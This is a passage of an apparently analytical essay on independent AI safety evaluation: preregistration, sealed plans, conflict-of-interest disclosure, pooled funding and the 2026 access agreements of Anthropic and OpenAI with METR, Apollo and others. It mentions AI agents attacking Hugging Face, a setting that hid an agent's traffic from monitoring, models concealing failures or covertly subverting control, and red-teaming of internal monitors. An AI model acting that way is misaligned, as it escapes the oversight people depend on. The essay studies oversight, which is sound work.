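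A developer has the most influence before the research team registers its study plan. It can offer access only for a question that is unlikely to produce damaging findings, and the registered plan will then cover only that question. The team could guard against this by registering its original proposal before negotiations start, so that readers can see what the developer asked it to remove.

### Evidence from medicine and psychology

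*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none were registered in advance, and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. The 25 published from 2000 onward were all registered before publication, and only two (8%) found a benefit on their main outcome. Twelve of those 25 found a benefit on another heart-related measure, so almost half might have reported a success if the researchers could have chosen their main outcome afterwards.

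Kaplan and Irvin say that their comparison cannot show that registration caused the drop. Every unregistered trial was older than every registered one, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain it. Their data make it less likely that the drop came from newer trials comparing drugs with tougher alternatives, because the share using a placebo hardly changed (60% before and 64% after). But ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials.

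The study also counted a trial as registered if it was registered before publication, even if the trial had already begun. Twelve of the 25 registered trials had received their first funding before the 1997 law that created the registry. Registering late could still have stopped those researchers from switching outcomes at the end, but it is not the same as fixing a plan before the work starts.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) compared standard psychology papers with registered reports, a format in which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. It found support for the first hypothesis in 96% of 152 standard papers but only 44% of 71 registered reports. The fixed plan, which stops researchers from choosing their results, may not explain the whole gap. The journal's promise also stops disappointing results from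 going unpublished, and researchers might use the format for ideas they already doubt.

*Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. It left out registered reports to look at preregistration alone. The share of positive results was practically the same, at 69% and 68%. The preregistered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116, and more of them included a calculation of the sample size needed (55% against 23%). But researchers who preregister may be more careful anyway, so even these benefits may not come from preregistration.

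The two psychology comparisons also counted results differently. Van den Akker and colleagues included nearly every statistical result in the unregistered papers, while Scheel and colleagues looked at one hypothesis per paper and counted partial support as positive. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* reported another null result, with registered trials of new cancer drugs as likely as unregistered ones to favor the drug. One possible explanation is that researchers registered trials early when they expected them to go well.

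The case for preregistration is therefore strongest when publication is also guaranteed. To get something close to a registered report, an AI evaluator would need both a registered plan and a right to publish.

The bias may also run in a different direction. Psychologists and drug researchers usually hope to find an effect, so preregistration should lower the share of positive results. An AI evaluator that depends on the developer for its next study may be tempted to find nothing wrong, so preregistration, if it worked, might lead to more reports of problems with models.

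The US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study used preregistration while Meta controlled the data. According to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, Meta could reject the academics' study designs only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026), one of the resulting papers, reports that the lead academics had the final say on the preregistered plan and that Meta could not block any results. The paper also labels an analysis that was not in the plan. Yet Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, described the arrangement as "independence by permission". In an interview published as *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), he said that the academics never held the raw data and that Meta refused one team's request for data on who follows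 whom. After a journal had accepted that team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that another team was using a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other. Meta also made 63 temporary changes to Facebook's news feed during one experiment, which altered what the comparison group saw. Preregistration committed the academics to an analysis, but it did not prevent changes to the product during the study or ensure that they knew what data to request.

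### Findings that nobody planned for

The main objection to preregistration is that safety testing often turns up problems nobody thought to look for. David Rein had to learn how Anthropic's monitoring system worked before finding a setting that hid an agent's traffic, so Rein could not have registered a test of that setting in advance. Charnock and colleagues warn that a hard deadline may discourage evaluators from following up an unexpected finding, and a rigid plan could do the same.

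A plan can still allow unplanned work. Researchers can label work in the report as confirmatory if it tests a claim they registered, or exploratory if it looks for new ones. How much the label matters depends on the kind of claim. One successful attack proves that a flaw exists, however the evaluator found it, so preregistration adds little. A rate or a comparison is easier to distort by choosing among results. A reassuring conclusion may need a plan most of all, because "we found no serious flaws" means little unless readers know where the evaluators planned to look and for how long.

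Researchers can also follow up an exploratory finding with a confirmatory test. Suppose the university team notices halfway through that most of the false reports follow prompts that mention a deadline. It can register a short second plan and test the idea on new tasks. This would take years in a heart trial, but perhaps only a day or two with a model.

Some evidence suggests that fixed plans don't make research less original. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a comparison in which 353 researchers reviewed 29 registered reports and 57 standard papers in psychology and neuroscience. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigor and saw no difference in novelty or creativity. This is only mildly reassuring for safety testing, because psychology experiments are rarely open-ended searches for flaws.

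Teams also depart from their plans for ordinary reasons, so they should keep a log of deviations. FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, considers changes acceptable if researchers list them all and explain how they affected the results. Reuel and colleagues recommend that evaluators timestamp and justify each change. Van den Akker and colleagues give an example in their own preregistered study. They planned to include 210 preregistered studies, ended up with 193, and explained the difference. After registering, they also decided to exclude hypotheses that predicted no effect, and they reported the result with and without those hypotheses to show that it barely changed. In an AI evaluation, the log should also record who asked for each change, because a cut in the number of runs means something different if the developer requested it.

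Permission to explore is of little use without access to the relevant systems. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators of the Hugging Face incident could not query the model involved or directly access relevant infrastructure data. A team that sees signs of deception in a finished model may also need earlier versions, since such behavior can grow during training and then become hidden.

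Charnock and colleagues recommend that the agreement include a process for requesting more access and require the developer to explain any refusal. They acknowledge that requests could delay the assessment or expose sensitive systems, and that the two sides may disagree about whether the evaluator needs the access. Drafters could reduce these problems by giving the developer two or three working days to answer and naming someone to settle disputes. The evaluator should also be free to publish that it asked for access and did not get it, in general terms if the details are secret.

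### Sealed plans and hidden test questions

Publishing the plan lets the developer see in advance what the team will test. If the team announces that it will test for false reports of success, the developer could train the model to avoid them on similar tasks without fixing the wider problem. Publishing a plan is also difficult when the model is unreleased, because even its name may be confidential.

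The team can solve both problems with a sealed plan. It might deposit the plan with a registry or a lawyer who keeps it private until an agreed date. It could also publish a hash, a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file. Changing one comma in the file produces a different string, and nobody can work backward from the string to the text. When the team later releases the plan, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that it matches. If the plan is short enough for someone to guess its wording, the team should add random text before computing the hash.

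A hash proves only that a file has not changed since the team published the hash. A dishonest team could publish hashes of ten plans and later reveal the one that suited its results. The registry should link each hash to a named study and require the team to reveal every plan by a fixed date, even if it abandons the study.

The developer can't be bound by terms it has never seen, so the team should seal only the plan's tasks and detailed scoring rules. The developer needs to know the model version, the access required, the number of runs and the dates. If the developer worries that the sealed part might involve something dangerous, an independent security expert could check it.

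Test questions need protection even after the study begins. Bucknall and colleagues explain that a developer can record the questions an evaluator sends through its API and might later use them in training. They report that, because of this concern, the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, gave OpenAI's o3 model only a "semi-private" set of questions and kept another set back. Leaked questions about hacking or weapons could also cause harm.

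Even if the plan is sealed, the evaluator reveals its questions to the developer as soon as it sends them. The agreement should forbid the developer from training on these questions, limit how long it may store them and restrict which staff may read them. The evaluator would struggle to detect a breach, so it should also hold back some questions for the next model. Bucknall and colleagues find that current methods of access give evaluators little privacy, and consider cryptographic and hardware-based methods as possible remedies.

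If the test is kept secret, outsiders can't repeat it. The team could publish a few sample questions and let a second evaluator check the rest.

### Preregistration in access agreements

Most developers' access agreements are confidential, so it is hard to know whether any require preregistration. Apollo Research's arrangement with OpenAI comes close, since the two agree in advance on which claims to test. But agreeing on the claims alone does not fix the tasks, the scoring or the stopping rule.

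An evaluator can register a study plan even if the developer doesn't require one, unless the confidentiality terms forbid revealing that the study exists. A small team with little bargaining power might therefore do best to ask only for permission to register, with the plan sealed until publication if necessary. The developer would give up very little by agreeing, and a refusal would be a useful warning before the team had put in months of work.

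## Disclosing funding, ties and terms

Preregistration lets readers see whether a study changed, but not whether the people running it had a reason to want a particular answer. A disclosure clause therefore requires the evaluator to tell readers what it received from the developer and how its staff are connected to the company. It also stops the developer from using confidentiality to block these disclosures.

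### What a clause can cover

The table shows what the university team might disclose, and what readers could miss if the clause only required the team to "disclose any conflicts of interest".

| Subject | What the team would disclose | What a vague clause could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | The amount and what it paid for | Whether the sum was trivial or paid everyone's salary |
| Free computing credits | Their value at list price, and whether they continue after the study | Credits for other projects that the team could lose |
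| Equity | Shares and options in the developer or its rivals | Shares held by a spouse |
| Past employment | Jobs and consulting over a fixed period, such as four years | A team member who left the developer last month |
| Expected employment | Job offers and talks about jobs | An offer that depends on nobody falling out |
| Personal ties | Partners, relatives and close friends at the developer | A marriage to an executive |
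| Access received | Model versions, dates, records seen and requests refused | Tests the team wanted to run but couldn't |
| Contract terms | The clauses on publication, review and ending access | A veto the developer did not need to use |

Small benefits can add up, so the clause should require researchers to disclose the total. MIT's conflict-of-interest policy (2017) defines the aggregate as everything a researcher receives from a single entity, including pay, sponsored travel and equity. An AI evaluator might get a modest fee for one project and much larger credits for another from the same company, and a reader of either report would want to know about both.

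The period a disclosure covers also matters. Bak-Coleman points out that the AEF-1 checklist question on employment covers only people who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. The journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. One evaluator in METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, but the checklist answer was "No" because talks are not employment. METR seems to have told readers about the talks anyway, since Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures for this.

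AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, and a conscientious evaluator could report a job offer under it. But an evaluator who would rather not disclose the offer can answer the specific question truthfully without mentioning it.

A tie to a rival can also distort a report, but in the opposite direction. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman notes that if Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule out the arrangement. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology go further with their expert panels. A panelist with ties to the maker of a competing drug can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

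Personal ties are the most awkward to publish, because they involve people who never agreed to appear in a report. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, requires its grant investigators to give it a list, updated every year, of family, romantic partners, close friends, previous employers, and mentors or mentees whose interests overlap with their grants. They don't disclose these ties to the public. An evaluator could also collect this information privately and publish only the type of tie and whether the staff member who has it worked on the assessment.

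### What readers can learn from the terms

Readers can judge an evaluator's findings only if they know the terms it worked under. Suppose an evaluator reports that it "found no evidence that the model conceals its failures". That is reassuring if the evaluator read the model's reasoning for a month and could publish anything, but it is very weak evidence if the evaluator spent three days with the public product and the developer could veto its report.

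Jurkovic and colleagues opened their October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report this way. They disclosed the company's veto and said that the review was "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Readers therefore know that the reviewers could not have caught an error visible only in the underlying data.

Disclosure matters even more when the developer redacts a lot of evidence. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Without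 this disclosure, readers might have thought that METR based its conclusions only on the weaker evidence left in the report.

Readers can learn from the terms which criticisms a report could not have contained, but not whether the evaluator had any. An evaluator should have the right to publish the relevant clauses word for word and not only describe them, because a description can omit important details. For example, "The developer reviewed the draft for confidential information" leaves out how broadly the contract defines confidential information. A developer could reasonably ask to keep security procedures and prices out of the published version, but it would struggle to justify treating its power to block a report as a trade secret.

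### SecureBio's practices

SecureBio has turned the disclosure parts of AEF-1 into rules for its own model assessments. It asks some for-profit firms to cover the cost of running an assessment, and accepts no money for other assessments. It never takes funding that depends on the results. It discloses its funding for the assessment in every public report, or says that there was none.

A report with no funding statement is ambiguous, because the evaluator may have received nothing or may have received a fee and left it out. Disclosing the absence of funding removes that ambiguity. If every report includes a funding statement, readers can also notice more easily when one is missing.

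SecureBio treats access in a similar way. It tests versions as close as possible to the ones customers will use, and also requests versions without safety filters or safety training, to see what the model could do if someone got around its safeguards. It reports which versions it had for each test and for how long. If its access was not good enough to assess some aspect of the model, it says so and explains the likely effect on its judgment of the risk. That explanation is the most useful part for readers who aren't biologists, because most people don't know what five days with a model is enough to establish. They can judge how far to trust the result if they read that five days was too short to rule out serious help with a pathogen.

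An evaluator that only recovers its costs can still depend financially on the contract. If those costs include salaries, it may have to lay people off when the contract ends, but if they cover only computing and laboratory bills, it is no worse off. SecureBio's summary does not define the costs, so a reader would need the figures in each report to know what they include. The summary covers funding, access and redactions but includes no commitment to publish the contract terms.

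The university team could write a three-sentence statement in SecureBio's style: "The developer paid us no fee. It gave us credits worth $40,000 at list price, which expire when the study ends. We could read the model's reasoning, but the developer refused our request for earlier versions, so we can't say when the false reports began."

### METR's money and social ties

METR has stricter funding rules than SecureBio. It takes no money from AI companies and can't accept gifts that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. Its supporters include foundations, individuals and the UK government's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

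In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, an undated fundraising post, Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees, though not from senior decision-makers and only for less than half of its funding. She also acknowledged that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave free model access as another example. METR has since ruled out employee donations but still accepts free model access.

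Apollo Research, which also evaluates models for developers, takes nearly the opposite approach to fees. According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally requests fair market pay for its work but refuses pay that depends on the outcome, as well as separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company may not work on that company's evaluation. Readers can see the size of a disclosed fee, but METR's free tokens have no published price. METR could fix this by reporting the tokens' value at list price for each developer.

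Social ties may be a bigger problem than money. In a passage that Gyges quotes, METR disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It also worked from Constellation, a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. That answers the charge that the investigator was examining a spouse's company, but a disclosure clause limited to existing ties would have missed any board talks held during the investigation. A duty to update disclosures for a year after publication would cover such cases.

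### Gyges's objection

Gyges compares METR with an accounting firm. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally have a conflict of interest, and so might one whose managers had similar ties to the client's managers. Gyges argues that, by this standard, METR would probably have to recuse itself from assessing Anthropic.

The essay also argues that an evaluator that refuses cash but accepts tokens worth millions of dollars is still taking something valuable, because tokens are what AI companies sell. METR had told the press that it had about 35 employees, which Gyges considers far too few to check a company with thousands.

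Gyges also traces a less direct link between METR and Anthropic. METR's recent funding included $10 million from a program at RAND, a research organization, which got the money from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving always meant the money for METR but concedes that this can't be proved. The link is weak evidence of influence because METR has many other donors. METR's *Updates* page lists commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. If that total includes the RAND grant, the grant makes up about a seventh of it.

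The point about social ties is harder to dismiss because METR supplied the evidence. But the quoted sentence leaves out how many staff have such ties and whether they assess their friends' employers. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review it publicly for conflicts of interest. The review would cost little relative to METR's budget and would give readers specific facts instead of a general admission.

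According to Curi, AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading developers are well suited to evaluate models. Barnes explains the overlap by saying that METR needs staff who follow the latest research closely to judge a developer's safety arguments, and that it competes with developers to hire them. An evaluator that excluded everyone with friends at Anthropic or OpenAI might be independent but miss flaws in those arguments.

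The shortage of experts excuses some ties better than others. People can't undo a friendship or a past job, but they can sell shares, and they can leave a project before they discuss working for the company they are assessing. The field loses little expertise by requiring them to do so. Anthropic's criteria already bar evaluators from holding equity in the company they evaluate.

### Rotation and cooling-off periods

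Rotation means replacing the evaluator after a set time, before familiarity with the company turns into loyalty. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recommend rotation for assessors who work with a single AI company and compare it with existing obligations for UK-listed companies.

AI evaluators may lose more from rotation than accountants do, because the continuous assessments that Charnock and colleagues favor depend on accumulated knowledge. A developer could also use rotation as a pretext for removing a critic, so the agreement should set the date of the change before there are any findings. Rotating the lead evaluator every two or three years, with some overlap, would preserve more knowledge than replacing the whole organization, but it wouldn't address the organization's fear of losing the contract.

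A cooling-off period is a required gap between working for a developer and evaluating it, or between evaluating it and going to work there. The first kind is easy to apply, since the evaluator only has to assign a new hire to a different company's models. The second does more to remove the temptation to please a future employer, but it limits people's careers. A one-year ban would make it harder for evaluators to recruit, especially because developers pay more. It may also be unenforceable. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, generally refuses to enforce agreements that stop people from changing jobs, and its courts have struck down some promises between companies not to hire each other's staff.

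Charnock and colleagues also mention contractual cooling-off periods, but to protect a developer's intellectual property when an evaluator who knows its secrets joins a rival. Such a clause might bar evaluators from joining competitors but not from joining the developer they assessed, which is the move that threatens independence. Drafters should check which companies the clause covers.

### What disclosure does to advice

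Disclosure doesn't remove the incentive to please the developer. A university team that tells readers it depends on the developer for access still wants access to the next model. Readers are supposed to discount the team's findings accordingly, but they may not know by how much.

In the best-known experiment on disclosing conflicts of interest, *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), students estimated the value of coins in a jar that they saw briefly and from a distance. An adviser, another student who had examined the jar more closely, suggested a figure. The estimators always earned more for being accurate. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate, while others earned more when it was high. The researchers varied whether the estimators knew how their adviser was paid.

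| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | About $16 | About $14 |
| A high estimate, undisclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| A high estimate, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Disclosure made the estimators more skeptical. They went about $6 below the advice when they knew of the conflict and about $3 below when they didn't. But the advisers raised their figures by $4, which more than canceled the extra caution and left the estimators worse off. The researchers suggested that advisers may have exaggerated because they expected people to discount their advice, and may also have felt that a warning gave them license to mislead.

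Later experiments show that the result depends on the setting. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found the effect again in 2011, but Ismayilov and Potters (2013), in *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps*, found that advisers lied about as often with disclosure as without it. Church and Kuang (2009) found that disclosure reduced bias when recipients could also pay to punish advisers. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest, and more of them declined it when they knew it would be disclosed.

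Unlike a student in a coin-jar experiment, an AI evaluator puts its name to its reports, makes some claims that other experts can check, and wants people to believe its next report. These pressures should limit deliberate exaggeration, but they do less to stop an honest evaluator from giving a friend's company the benefit of the doubt.

Even expert readers may not adjust for a disclosed conflict of interest. In a randomized trial at a medical journal, showing peer reviewers the authors' conflict-of-interest disclosures had no noticeable effect on how they rated the papers (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019). Disclosure therefore probably works best when somebody can act on it, such as a regulator that refuses reports from evaluators with shares in the developer. Sah and Loewenstein's result also suggests requiring disclosure before work begins, while evaluators can still sell the shares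 or turn down the fee. European law takes this approach with researchers who apply for non-public data from large online platforms. They must disclose their funding in the application.

### Pooled funding

A common fund would change the incentive. Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Based on 2025 spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, that would be about $10 million to $50 million per company, which they compare to the audit fees of large US companies. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, and philanthropists could also contribute.

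An evaluator paid by one developer can lose all its income by upsetting that developer. If eight companies paid equally into a fund and one left in anger, the fund would lose 12.5% of its income, and the loss would be spread across every evaluator it supported. The formula also stops a company from cutting its contribution after a bad report, as long as someone else decides which spending counts as "related to general-purpose AI".

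The fund's weak points are its founding and governance. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum bring the founders together and provide the initial money, but the Forum's members are the companies the fund would assess. These companies could appoint a cautious board or write eligibility criteria that exclude their critics. Contributions would also be voluntary unless a law required them, and if two or three companies supplied most of the money, a threat by one of them to leave would still put pressure on the fund.

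Pooling does little to address personal ties or the prospect of a job, so the fund would need its own rules on both. Koivula and Tlaie also propose a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate. The fund could also buy tokens at list price and distribute them. This would end the awkward gifts of tokens that METR and others rely on, but only if developers agreed to sell to whomever the fund chose.

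A developer can pay its full contribution and still refuse access to the chosen evaluator. This would give it a veto over the selection, and evaluators would again have a reason to please it. To prevent this, the fund's membership agreement would have to require each contributor to give access to the evaluators the fund selects. It would have to allow refusals only on stated grounds, such as a security risk, and have an outside reviewer decide whether those grounds are real.

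## What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to in 2026

Because there is no common fund, each developer still chooses its own evaluators and negotiates terms with them. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI did this more openly than before, after their chief executives promised outsiders much deeper access.

### The September pledges

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the first commitment. In a passage of *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Gyges quotes, he proposed that every frontier developer give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trained them. Amodei called this the key step in verifying any promise to slow down, and committed Anthropic to it whether or not other companies followed.

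On September 12, Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge, which Mowshowitz describes as a response to Anthropic's. Details of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had also alarmed people in the field, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

"Employee-like" is a loose standard because employees of the same company have very different access. An engineer who trains models can see things that a recruiter can't. But most employees can read internal messages and ask a colleague a question without permission. Critics later measured OpenAI's agreements against these freedoms.

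Ten days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessments. They rest on two definitions, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A safety claim is a specific statement about a model that evidence can test. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing an activity's risks. OpenAI wanted several assessors to examine different parts of its safety cases, and said their access should let them challenge its assumptions. The principles also gave developers time to fix problems before an assessor published them, and let developers request redactions.

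Apollo Research argued for more access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, published on September 29, 2026. Apollo pointed out that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from a model that the company is already using internally, and they may depend as much on the company's monitoring as on the model. Apollo concluded that meaningful testing required access equivalent to an employee's, though seven weeks later it accepted much less than that from OpenAI.

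### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had started giving six METR staff employee-like access. METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic could require narrow redactions but could not veto a report.

*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, adds that the six could use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessment team. Anthropic also gave them company hardware and a place to work. The risk team's access is a more useful benchmark than "employee-like" access because it specifies which employees. An evaluator that can see nearly everything the risk team sees is in a good position to say whether that team missed something.

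The lack of a veto got the most attention abroad. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) opened with the fact that the company could not silence the six evaluators. But the announcement was the company's own short summary of the agreement, and it doesn't establish what "narrow" means.

METR's terms are also not standard at Anthropic, which gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic is working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with several other organizations, including Hugging Face. Readers of a SecureBio report on Claude therefore shouldn't assume that SecureBio had METR's protections.

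Security is a good reason to give fewer people deep access, but it doesn't seem to explain why an evaluator with less access should also have weaker publication rights. Such an evaluator has fewer secrets to reveal, so Anthropic could safely give it at least as much freedom to publish. The difference more likely reflects METR's bargaining power, since losing METR over a publication clause would have embarrassed Anthropic after Amodei's pledge.

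### METR's assessment of research acceleration

On November 5, METR published the first major report from its deeper access. It studied how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the speed-up came from using AI to do the research. This matters for safety because a company whose AI systems help build their successors may have less time to notice and fix dangerous behavior.

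Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power used for training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyze data.

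METR could publish its main estimates. Several of them use AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test results into a single score.

| What METR estimated | Published figure |
|---|---|
| Current rate of improvement on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise METR |
| Growth in AECI scores since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
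| The same comparison under other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same comparison with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | A majority, perhaps about 80% |

A figure of 1.9 means that Anthropic's models gained in one year what would have taken nearly two at the earlier rate. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to standard tests than other companies' models.

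### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report. METR disclosed that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that had best informed the conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up rival developers by revealing confidential information.

The right to redact any non-public information sounds broader than the narrow redactions in the October announcement. METR started the work in August, before Amodei's pledge, so earlier terms may have governed some of it. But this was the first time the public could see how Anthropic used its redaction rights, and the company removed a great deal.

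Anthropic's reason is plausible. The best evidence that AI is speeding up research would presumably include which tasks the company has automated, how it did so and what it gained. A rival could use much of that to speed up its own research. Amodei had just argued that the industry should slow down, so helping other developers go faster would be a safety problem as well as a commercial one.

By the same reasoning, an honest developer could remove the most important evidence from any report on research acceleration, because that evidence can itself be a trade secret. The university team, by contrast, could publish its error rate without revealing any training methods. Readers also can't tell how much of the redacted material would help a competitor and how much would only embarrass Anthropic.

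METR's right to disclose the effect of redactions gave readers some protection. Its table of withheld evidence and notes in the text covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. But METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

Readers therefore got METR's conclusions, some of the evidence, and a rough description of the rest. They could tell that METR was very uncertain and that its conclusions about risk did not rest on the published index alone. But they could not check whether they would have interpreted the redacted evidence as METR did, which is a serious loss because METR reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that "most" of the METR staff who worked on the assessment judged that the rate had roughly doubled, which suggests that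 some who had seen the evidence were not persuaded.

Cotra (2026) had warned about this problem six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra argued that outside evaluators can't yet verify safety the way an auditor checks accounts, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. Other researchers need to see the evidence to improve those methods. An evaluator's private judgment may be right, but nobody else can learn from it how to make the next judgment.

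### What deeper access revealed

METR criticized Anthropic despite the redactions. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version, which METR was allowed to read, Anthropic was less certain and gave a central estimate just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

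METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement of "less than two" was true, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An evaluator that had read only the public report could not have discovered how close the estimate was to two.

In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its own early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had the same redaction rights over this review.

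Here METR disputed a judgment that mattered to Anthropic and published its disagreement. This is better evidence of METR's freedom than its earlier reviews, in which it accepted the company's main conclusion. But METR still agreed that the overall risk was low, so nobody has yet seen how the arrangement would work if METR found that Anthropic should stop using a model.

According to NPR, the redacted report raised concerns about how close the leading companies were to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, and some people in the field were calling for new regulation. An evaluator's conclusion can evidently influence the debate even when most of the best evidence is missing, which makes it more important that the conclusion is right.

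### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI said assessors would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needed. These resources include training data, source code and versions of models saved during training, known as checkpoints.

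| Assessor | Subject | Team and duration | Planned publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | Two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment of monitoring is planned | Not public | Independent publication, details not public |
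| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and similar behavior | Six weeks from early December | One report |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | Not public | Findings as the work progresses, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's agreement is one of the two that the public knows most about. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team that will investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to align or control them or their successors. The team will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that tough tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The first report will cover the claim about training, and the second will cover the other three. Both will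 list the questions that Apollo could not assess.

The four claims give Apollo a clear target, since each could be false. They also limit the assessment to subversion, so it might not cover other problems the team notices along the way. Apollo has worked on this subject with OpenAI before, including joint tests of training meant to prevent models from scheming. That experience is valuable, but Apollo may now be judging methods it helped develop.

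METR's first assessment covers only one training run, in which the model learned by trial and error from rewards. Within that run, METR would set its own priorities and change its searches and experiments as it went, subject to agreed access and safety arrangements. OpenAI said the agreement on the second assessment, of its monitoring, was only preliminary. That assessment has a recent precedent. METR reported on October 22 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities.

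Goodfire's role looks more like a supplier's than an outside critic's. OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement resembled contract work, which he welcomed. He also relays a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Anthropic also has a tie to Goodfire, as an earlier investor. Readers of Goodfire's published findings would need to know about both developers' ties to the company.

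### Transluce's terms

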